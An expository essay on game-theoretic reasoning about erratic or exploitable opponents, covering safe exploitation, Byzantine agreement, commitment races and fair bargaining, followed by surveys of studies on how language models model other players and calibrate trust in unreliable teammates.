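| **Near-equilibrium play** | Not built for a particular opponent | 56 |

The best replies were brittle. A60, a very weak program, lost 2,170 to the best reply designed for it but beat all six of the best replies designed for other programs. The restricted response designed for A60 won 582 from it, while near-equilibrium play won 93.

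Near-equilibrium play scored higher on average than three of the seven restricted responses. Restricted responses help most when an agent can recognise its opponent. In a further test, a program learned during each match which of four restricted responses to use. It did better than near-equilibrium play against two programs it had never met, while a version using best replies did badly against them.

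The models in these tests usually came from 5 million hands of play, although a million could be enough. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the method needs many observations and can overfit. A column player that has just seen two Bs has far less evidence, so it should keep *p* low.

### Risking only what the other agent has given away

Even a restricted response can lose money when the model is wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that this is possible in some repeated games if the player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

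In one of their methods, the player keeps a balance that starts at zero. In each round, it picks the strategy that does best against its model, among those whose worst-case loss is no greater than the balance. After seeing the opponent's move, it works out how much its strategy would earn against that move on average and adds the excess over the value of the game to the balance. It uses the average because actual winnings are partly luck, and a player that risked its lucky winnings would lose the guarantee.

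In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the safe player can safely exploit an opponent only after that opponent makes a strictly dominated choice. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, but the opponent also has a fourth option that always scores −3 for it. The value of the game is 0, and the safe player begins by choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often. If the opponent plays rock every time, this strategy still earns 0 on average, so the balance never grows and the safe player can never exploit the pattern. If the opponent picks the fourth option once, the balance rises to 3. The safe player can then play paper, risking 1 each time, and each further rock adds 1 to the balance.

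In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) cap expected losses at a fixed amount. Their program compares the opponent's choices with equilibrium play and acts on a difference only when the statistical evidence is strong. It then computes a type of restricted response, calculates exactly how much it could lose per hand on average against the worst possible opponent, and rejects it if that loss exceeds the cap.

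In tests on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the cap was 0.15 chips a hand. By the end of 800 hands, the program was winning an average of 0.21 chips a hand more than equilibrium play against 24 flawed opponents. A player that knew each opponent's strategy exactly would have won 1.17 more. Another program used the same model but chose at random between equilibrium play and a best reply. It won 0.23 more, but the right opponent could have taken 2.04 chips a hand from it.

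Li and Huang also tested an opponent that pretended to be weak and then punished the program for exploiting it. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand to this trick with the cap and 1.25 without it. But this protection made the program slow to act. When an opponent's errors were small and spread over many situations, the program had enough evidence to act against only 1 opponent in 12 after 800 hands, and 7 in 12 after 5,000.

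The exact calculation is practical only in small games, and Jeary and Turrini say the usual ways of computing the equilibria needed for safe exploitation don't scale to full-sized poker. Trained programs can exploit opponents without computing an equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker program that won more than its baseline did against every weak opponent tested, and nearly broke even against equilibrium play in Leduc. But these results don't guarantee a limit on how much the program could lose to a new opponent.

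### Groups with faulty members

A group may need to agree on a plan even though some of its members could do anything. Computer scientists call such members Byzantine. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree whether to attack, although some may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who can then exchange messages. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

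Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act alike if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal and a loyal commander must be obeyed. But if the commander is the traitor and did order the second lieutenant to retreat, the second has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

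Four generals can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, which is a majority even if the traitor lies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

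In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. Nine generals can't tolerate three traitors, for example, because if they could, three generals could each act out the parts of three of the nine and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can show the others exactly what the commander signed. These results assume that messages arrive on time, so that the generals can tell when one is missing.

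Byzantine fault tolerance makes no assumption about the faulty members, but it does assume that everyone else follows the instructions. That assumption is doubtful when the members belong to different people, each of whom might change a program to save money or effort. In 2005, Amitanand Aiyer and colleagues proposed the BAR model, named after its three kinds of member:

- **Byzantine** members may do anything, for any reason.
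- **Altruistic** members follow the instructions even when they would gain by departing from them.
- **Rational** members follow the instructions only if doing so serves their interests.

A system built on this model has to work even when a limited number of its members are Byzantine and any number of the rest are rational. Aiyer and his co-authors built a backup service in which members store each other's files. A rational member might ignore requests to save bandwidth, so the system penalizes members who don't respond and lets the others collect evidence of cheating. An agent in such a group can therefore keep assuming that most members are minimally rational while preparing for a few to whom the assumption doesn't apply.

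In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern defined a kind of equilibrium that accounts for both erratic players and coalitions. An equilibrium is *t*-immune if no choice by any *t* players can make the others worse off than if everyone followed it. It is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* players can gain by changing their strategies together. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but it may not be immune to even one erratic player.

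In the only equilibrium of Ginsberg's game, row plays A and column plays D. If row plays B by mistake, column gets 1 instead of 2, so the game has no 1-immune equilibrium. Maximin play protects column from row's mistakes, but it is not a best reply to A.

Halpern uses a simple bargaining game to show how this problem grows with the size of the group. If everyone stays at the table, each person gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no group can gain by leaving together, but if one erratic person leaves, everyone who stays gets nothing. If each of the others stays with an independent probability of 99%, staying is worth 1.83 on average in a group of 10 and only 0.74 in a group of 100. In a group of 70 or more, a rational member should leave.

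### Pretending to be erratic

A fallback may also change how the other agent behaves. When the column player switches from D to C, a row player that picks A gets 3 instead of 2, so a rational row player may want to seem erratic.

In the earlier worked example, the column player played C after seeing two Bs and returned to D after six As. Suppose a sound row player deliberately plays two Bs and then six As. The table gives the total payoffs over these eight rounds.

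| | Row player's total | Column player's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always plays A, column plays D** | 16 | 16 |
| **Row feigns, column falls back on C** | 20 | 12 |
| **Row feigns, column falls back on maximin play** | 13.6 | 13.6 |

If column falls back on C, row gains 4 points from the trick and column loses 4. If column falls back on maximin play, row loses 2.4. A longer pattern would not help row either, because each B loses it at least 1.6 points and prolongs the fallback by about five rounds, in each of which row gains only 0.2. So column should prefer C when row is probably broken, and maximin play when row may be watching how column reacts. Rothe argues more generally that a rational strategy must not give a rational opponent a reason to pretend to be irrational.

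In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the advantages of seeming irrational. A threat has no effect on someone who can't understand it or doesn't care about the consequences. Schelling observed that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate values that make them harder to threaten. In a negotiation, someone who appears willing to wreck a deal over a small sum may get that sum from a more reasonable opponent.

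But seeming erratic helps an agent only if the other side's fallback is good for that agent. In the larger version of Ginsberg's game, row gets 4 by playing E when column trusts it to be rational and plays D. If column stops trusting row and plays C, row can get at most 3.

### A small chance of an unusual type

A player may also gain by pretending to be unusually cooperative. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, where backward induction implies defecting in every round. They assumed a small chance that a player was committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

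The payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects) show why a small chance can matter. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 1% chance that player 2 plays tit-for-tat and a 99% chance that he always defects. She could defect throughout, or she could cooperate until either he defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Compared with constant defection, the second plan loses her 1 point in the first round if he always defects. If he plays tit-for-tat, it gains her 2 points for every round except one, or 100 points in a game of 51 rounds. Her expected gain is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, slightly more than her expected loss of 0.99.

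If the game is long enough, rational players can't all defect from the start. If player 1 is willing to cooperate with someone who might be committed to tit-for-tat, a rational player 2 has a reason to act as if he is. Once he defects, he reveals that he isn't and loses her cooperation. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit. The limit depends on the chance that player 2 really is committed to tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate nearly all the time.

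This imitation benefits both players, but a reputation for being unusual can also hurt others. In two more papers published that year, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, considered a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor costs money, but the store may still fight the early ones so that later ones suspect it enjoys fighting and stay away.

Rothe objects that this approach requires a specific belief about what irrational players do. He cites a result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986), which implies that a theorist who can choose this belief freely can find an equilibrium for almost any combination of payoffs that gives each player at least their guaranteed minimum. Predicting cooperation therefore requires explaining why players would suspect tit-for-tat and not some other unusual strategy.

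### Commitment races

An agent that can bind itself in advance doesn't have to pretend to be irrational. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. A responder who has irrevocably promised to reject anything below 9 will get 9 from a rational proposer who knows about the promise. But the proposer can use the same tactic by irrevocably promising to offer only 1, so each side wants to commit first. Writers on AI conflict call this a commitment race. If both sides make these promises, neither gets anything.

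In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) argues that intelligent agents might enter such a race knowing the danger. An agent may think beforehand that the other will probably give way and that the likely gain is worth the risk, even though both sides would regret a conflict afterwards because some deal would have been better for both.

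DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why agents may prefer not to look at each other's commitments before making their own, even though looking could help them avoid conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each use a program to bargain, and Alice has registered hers on a server that Bob can inspect. If Bob looks, he can avoid making a demand that conflicts with hers. But Alice knows that someone who looks is probably willing to adjust, so she may have written her program to demand more from anyone who has looked. Bob may therefore do better to commit without looking, at the risk of a conflict. He faces the same problem if his program automatically lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible.

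### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

One proposed remedy, which DiGiovanni attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to reject unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the responder considers 5 out of 10 fair. If the proposer proposes to keep *k*, where *k* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*k*. The proposer then expects to get slightly less than 5, so he would have done better to offer an equal split.

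| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

Rejecting every unfair offer would also remove the proposer's gain, but the responder would get nothing when the proposer had made an honest mistake or couldn't change his offer. Under this policy, the responder still accepts most of these offers. The policy also makes earlier commitments less useful, because the responder treats an offer of 1 the same way whether or not the proposer has promised not to raise it.

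Column can use the same idea against a row player that may be feigning. Suppose column plays C with probability *c* during its fallback. Each B then lowers row's payoff by at least 2 − 2*c* but prolongs the fallback by nearly five rounds, each worth *c* to row. Feigning is therefore unprofitable when *c* is below about 0.29. At that level, column averages about 1.9 against a real coin tosser, slightly more than with maximin play, but its guaranteed payoff falls to about 1.7.

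The remedy of rejecting low offers has several weaknesses. Once a proposer has offered 1, accepting pays 1 and rejecting pays nothing, so in a single encounter a responder who cares only about money fails the test of minimal rationality by rejecting. The policy makes sense only if the responder can commit to it in advance or has a reputation to protect, and it deters only proposers who know about it.

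The responder also has to know what the proposer would get after a rejection. If the proposer can get 3 elsewhere, an acceptance probability of 5/9 gives him an average of 9 × 5/9 + 3 × 4/9, or about 6.3, so he does better by demanding 9 than by offering an even split. To prevent this, the responder would have to accept less than a third of the time. Two people may also disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks 6 to 4 is fair and the responder thinks 5 to 5 is, they lose the whole amount about one time in six, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

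DiGiovanni mainly objects that the policy solves the problem only if almost everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to it. Suppose a share *s* of responders accept anything and the rest follow the policy. A proposer who can't tell them apart and demands 9 expects about 9*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 + 4*s*, which is more than 5 even if *s* is small. If the responders who follow the policy accepted only half the time, the proposer would expect 4.5 + 4.5*s*, which is more than 5 only if *s* is above one-ninth, but more deals would fail.

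DiGiovanni disagrees with people who expect highly capable agents to reason alike and therefore all settle on fair demands. Two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. The fair agent also deliberately ignores the other side's commitments, so it can't be sure that the other side won't do the same. DiGiovanni still expects very aggressive demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

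Yudkowsky has also suggested that each side prepare a list of possible settlements. Each side starts with the settlement it considers fair, then adds settlements that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. They settle where the lists meet, and neither can gain by making its list more selfish. DiGiovanni objects that an agent confident of winning may refuse to take part, because the lists make disagreement less harmful and so encourage the other side to demand more. The other side could promise not to raise its demand, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the lists.

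## What language models assume about other players

In Ginsberg's plan for teams of agents, the designer decides what each agent assumes about the others. Nobody does this for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model learns from a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Any assumptions it has about other players come from this training, and researchers have to infer them from its choices. When researchers say a model "expects" something of an opponent, they may mean only that its choice would be sensible if the expectation were true.

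### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Much of this research uses a single game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can't exceed 66.7, even if everyone picks 100. Any guess above 66.7 is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that some other guess never does worse and sometimes does better. If nobody makes such a guess, the target can't exceed 44.4, and if everyone expects this and stays at or below 44.4, it can't exceed 29.6. Iterated deletion of dominated guesses continues down to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

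People usually stop long before that. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the average first guess was 36.7 in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment with the game. Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed level-k models in the mid-1990s to explain such results. A level-0 player picks at random, so its guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses 33.3, and a level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

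A later version, the cognitive hierarchy model, lets players expect others to be at a mixture of lower levels. In an example from *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025), a level 2 player thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so it expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7.

A player's guess shows how much reasoning the player expects from the others, which may be less than the player can do. The target was about 24.5 among Nagel's subjects, so someone who could follow the deletion to 0 should still have guessed about 24.

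Reading a model's guess this way assumes that the model can work out the right reply to the guesses it expects from others. Kader and Lee checked this before their experiment by telling six models what the other players had guessed, and all six replied appropriately. The models then played the ordinary game, in which they had to predict the others' guesses. The three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, played at least one or two levels higher on average than the three standard models.

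### Guesses against people and against other models

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave three versions of the same prompt to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all available in October 2025. The versions described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 answers in total. Kim compared median guesses because a model's answers often split between 0 and some much higher number.

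Twenty-one of the models guessed lower against AIs than against humans, which was the pattern Kim was looking for. Across these models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them had a median of exactly 0 against both kinds, while the other nine lowered their guesses by degrees. The seven models outside this group did neither. The table gives the medians for some of the models.

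| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite** | 15 | 3 | 15 |

Kim calls the ability to distinguish between opponents self-awareness, but uses the term to describe behaviour, not consciousness. A simpler explanation for most of the difference in guesses is that models have picked up the common idea that computers are more logical than people, which would lead them to guess lower against AIs without representing themselves at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite guessed much lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim still classed it as lacking self-awareness because its guess rose again for AIs "like you".

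Only the difference between the two AI versions could be evidence of how a model views itself, and it is small, averaging 1.15 points across the 21 models. Twelve models were already at 0 and could not go lower, as Kim acknowledges. The other nine all guessed lower against AIs like themselves, but the phrase "like you" may simply have led them to expect more capable opponents.

A model that took the phrase literally might not have guessed any lower. If its opponents really chose by the same procedure, as in Ginsberg's common rationality, all the players would make the same guess and tie, whether they guessed 50 or 0, so the model would have no reason to prefer 0. Guessing 0 makes more sense for a model that treats the others as separate players who reason very deeply.

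### Too much faith in other models

Kim's prompts only described the opponents, so the models never played anyone, and nobody calculated a target or paid a prize. But we can use the medians Kim lists to estimate what would have happened.

If the 21 models had played each other, each with its median guess against "other AI models", the average would have been about 4.0 and the target about 2.7. GPT-4 would have won with a guess of 1, and the twelve models that guessed 0 would have lost. With all 28 models in the game, the average would have been about 7.8 and the target about 5.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. A guess of 0 is right only against a group whose guesses are almost all 0, so the twelve models overestimated how well the others would reason.

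The models did better against humans. A guess of 20 makes sense if the others will average 30, but Nagel's subjects averaged 36.7, so the models' guesses implied somewhat more reasoning than those people showed. Kim warns that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority" and might discount what people tell them. In this game, though, the models were right to guess higher against humans, and their guesses were still slightly too low.

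Research from 2024 found that language models overestimate how rational people are. Later results from the guessing game mostly agree. Teo cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed about 18 and people about 37. But the size of the error depends on the model and on the people. In Teo's own experiment, the largest version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, guessed 44.4 nearly every time. That is the best guess only if everyone else picks about 66.7, the highest guess that isn't weakly dominated, so the model greatly underestimated how much other players reason. And some groups of people guess much lower than Nagel's did.

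### What people expect of language models

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 72 university students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students first played several versions of the guessing game against each other, then played against ChatGPT and Claude. They learned no results until the end.

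The students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against the language models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average, while 37.7% guessed higher, by 7.3 points. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

Part of the drop may have come from practice, because everyone faced the language models last. In one of the four sessions, the students played the matching game against humans before any other version, so they had the least time to think about it. Without that session, the drop in the average is 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is also somewhat uncertain (*p* = 0.066).

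Barak and Costa-Gomes also asked the students to explain their guesses. Of the eleven who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. The second reason is odd, since three players who all guess 50 also share the prize equally.

Both models guessed 50. ChatGPT's explanation cited the centipede game, which has nothing to do with choosing a number in the middle. The students who guessed 0 had badly overestimated their opponents, but they still won. With two guesses of 50 and one of 0, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so a player who learned only that they had won would have had no reason to doubt their view of the models.

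The models in this experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, are now very old. If people still expect language models to guess 0, that expectation is more accurate for many of Kim's models than it was for these two.

### Knowing an opponent's level and inferring it

A model can start from an opponent's label, but to play well it also has to estimate how that particular opponent reasons and adjust its own play. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) separated these two abilities in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*.

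The study began with a search for better games, because famous ones have two weaknesses. A model may have read the answers, and players at different levels of reasoning may make the same move. In a simple game about dividing some items, for example, a level-0 player might claim a certain bundle. A level-1 player claims whatever is left, and a level-2 player then claims the original bundle, so that move doesn't show whether a player is at level 0 or level 2.

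One of their new games puts five players in a ring. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's and another 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. If both neighbours pick 20, the best choice is 17. The best reply to 17 is 14, and the best reply to 14 is 11. But the best reply to 11 is 18, because 18 + 3 is more than 8 + 10. A model therefore can't get the right answer by subtracting 3 at every level, and the first ten levels of reasoning all lead to different choices.

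Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, played this game and three others against opponents at up to ten levels. When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models were generally accurate, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than from working out a reply incorrectly. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, though the size of the drop varied by game. Models did much better when their written reasoning addressed what the opponent was thinking.

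Earlier models could miss even a simple pattern. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play rock-paper-scissors against a program with a fixed rule. After a loss it repeated its move, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People beat this program by 24.7 points on average, but the models lost to it by 15.6. Claude 3.7 was the only model that beat it. The models did better than people against a program with a different fixed rule.

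*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models are better at this. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was an algorithm that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. GPT-5 changed its depth of reasoning to suit the opponent and did better than the human participants.

They also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that anticipated the employee's reactions. Some models were also told to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The table shows average payoffs per round.

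| Model | Choice only | Prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| **DeepSeek** | 18.0 | 25.1 | About the same as chance |
| **GPT-4.1** | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

GPT-5 earned 26.6 without the instruction. Neither that payoff nor GPT-4.1's 27.8 was statistically different from what people earned. The instruction helped all three models in the table, including Gemini, whose predictions were worse than coin tosses, so better prediction can't fully explain the gains. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

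### Models that keep the same level

Teo argues that language models are "static" level-k players, meaning that a model picks a depth of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps it whatever happens during play. The evidence comes from a single-author working draft and covers only Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes.

The main test was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6. People typically begin by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as they see what others do. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the models, average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

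When the largest model was shown the others' average contribution, it raised its own by about half a token or more for each additional token in that average, much as people do. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it almost never cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt identified that round as the last.

Teo takes this as a failure of backward induction, but the last round has no later round to reason back from. Keeping a token there strictly dominates contributing it for anyone who cares only about their own tokens. The model may have violated the dominance standard, or it may have had some other goal. Models with additional instruction-following training contributed more at the start than those without it, which suggests a learned preference for cooperation.

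Larger models may also behave differently. Teo notes that models in another 2026 study did defect in the final round. Kader and Lee found that models moved to higher levels over ten rounds of the guessing game when they learned the average after each round. This second finding is weaker evidence against Teo than it looks, because a player could guess two-thirds of the previous average every time. Its guesses would then fall towards 0, as if it were reasoning more deeply, even if its view of the others stayed the same.

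### When actions don't follow from beliefs

All of these studies infer beliefs from choices. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs directly inside three open models. In their simplest experiment, a model repeatedly played a two-by-two game against an opponent that chose between its options with fixed probabilities. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates those probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it moves.

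The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the probe's estimate than it did with its own choices. For Llama 3.1, acting on the estimate would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. Sobotka and colleagues call this shortfall the belief-action gap.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for the probe's output. The same kind of formula, trained on the raw history of the game, estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well, because that estimate is little more than a count of past moves. But the models had seen that history too and failed to make good use of it. They also fell short of the best reply to their own stated estimates. Putting the probe's estimates into the prompt changed what the models did but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

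In the example game that Sobotka and colleagues print, option B gives the model a payoff of 9.6 or 7.9 where A gives 4.2 or 4.4, so B strictly dominates A. Yet the accompanying history shows the model choosing A in at least two rounds. If that history comes from actual play, the model was not minimally rational in those rounds, whatever it believed about its opponent.

The prompt required the models to answer with only a single letter, so they could not work anything out in writing. This may be why the results differ so much from Zhang and Sarkar's, whose models could reason first and seldom got the reply wrong. The gap may be much smaller in models that reason before they answer.

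The models' estimates also became less responsive as a game went on, changing by about the amount that Bayes' rule requires at first but by too little later. By the tenth round, the match between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half of its initial value. A player that updates this way could be slow to notice that a previously sound opponent had become erratic.

### One default or several

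Most of Kim's models treated humans and AIs very differently, but they may have had the same default assumption about both. If a player assumes only that the others will avoid weakly dominated guesses, it expects nobody to go above 66.7 and should guess no higher than 44.4. The median guesses of all 21 models fit this assumption, whichever opponents the prompt described. The description of the opponents may have changed only how many further layers of reasoning the models expected from them.

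The guessing game can't confirm that the models held this default, because a player who thinks the others choose at random also guesses below 44.4. Ginsberg's game would be a better test, because a model playing column should choose D only if it confidently expects row to play A. An experimenter could describe row as a person, an AI or a faulty program and see when the model switched to C. Kneeland's ring games could then show how many further layers of rationality the model assumed.

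Any such test should avoid familiar wording and numbers. Textbooks discuss both the equilibrium of 0 and the much higher guesses that people make, so a model could give Kim's typical answers from memory. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes checking for this by rephrasing and repeating famous games, but reports no results. Zhang and Sarkar cite evidence that models may keep playing the textbook strategy after an experimenter changes the payoffs and makes it wrong.

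A single guess also can't show when a model would give up its default. *BehaviorBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because models play the guessing game against records of real people and learn after each round whether they won. A harder case would be a model that believes it is facing an advanced AI but sees its opponent guess 50 in every round. The model would have to decide whether to trust the label or the opponent's past guesses, which Kim's experiment did not provide.

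## How language-model teams respond to unreliable members

Language models working as a team can adjust how much they rely on each teammate based on its past performance. Researchers have mostly tested this with teammates that give wrong answers, so the results concern reliability and bear only indirectly on rationality. An agent that makes arithmetic mistakes can still be minimally rational. But an agent faces a similar problem whether its teammate seems unreliable or irrational. After a failure, it has to decide how much trust to withdraw and for how long.

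### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents gave up resources to check each other's work. Four agents can escape from a room only if one of them gives a four-part password. Each agent can work out one part by solving its own arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

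Each agent starts a game with four coins. In each round, it can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one living agent dies at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the rest score nothing.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script and always has the fourth puzzle, so Chen could decide when D would be wrong. Nobody tells the other agents about D's mistakes, so they have to infer the mistakes from a volunteer's death, or from a disagreement about the fourth answer after one of them has checked it.

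Some models check a lot regardless of who their teammates are. Chen therefore compared each model, which carried a running summary from game to game, with a memoryless copy that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. If the model with memory checks less than its memoryless copy, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game by A, B and C combined. The last column covers the ten games after D's only mistake.

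| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. Flash barely changed. GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, but Chen's table and appendix are inconsistent about whether its drop is statistically significant.

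### The culprit or the whole team

Chen also found that after D's mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 7% and 3% for their memoryless copies. For Opus and Sonnet, the share stayed at about a quarter. Chen concluded that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrate their checks on the member that made the mistake, while Opus and Sonnet recheck everyone.

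Multiplying each share by the number of checks gives a rough estimate of how many checks went to D and how many to the other agents. Each cell below lists the number for D first.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 0.2 and 2.6 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.1 and 2.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 2.0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 1.2 and 3.7 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.5 and 1.6 |
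| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.3 and 4.0 | 0.5 and 1.7 | 0.5 and 1.6 |

Chen's split looks less clear in these estimates because it depends on which comparison is used. Compared with a team whose D was always right, Gemini Pro made 0.8 more checks of D after the mistake and 1.4 more of the others. Opus made about 0.4 more of each. Sonnet made no extra checks of anyone, on average. Only GPT-5.1 aimed most of its extra checks at D.

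Rechecking everyone can be sensible because, when a volunteer dies, the survivors know that some part of the password was wrong but may not know which part.

The estimates show that most of the original fall in checking involved A, B and C, which are copies of one model. GPT-5.1 hardly ever checked D even without memory, so its checking of D could not fall much. The models may have learned that the whole team was reliable, or just that volunteering early works. Chen replies that a general habit of checking less would not depend on D's record. This is a good reply for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro, which checked more after a single mistake, but not for Sonnet.

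### Recovery and clustered failures

The models could also lose trust they had already formed in D. In one version, D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game and Sonnet 2.87, both more than with a reliable D. As D went on giving right answers after a failure, the models gradually checked less, but most did not return within eleven games to their lowest level of checking, which they had reached within a few games when D had a clean record.

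The timing of the failures affected whom the models checked. The table gives the share of checks that Opus and Sonnet aimed at D, averaged over the games in which D was right. For comparison, the last column gives the average probability that an observer would assign to D being erratic if it saw every failure, assumed that D never changes, and updated with the rates from the earlier worked example.

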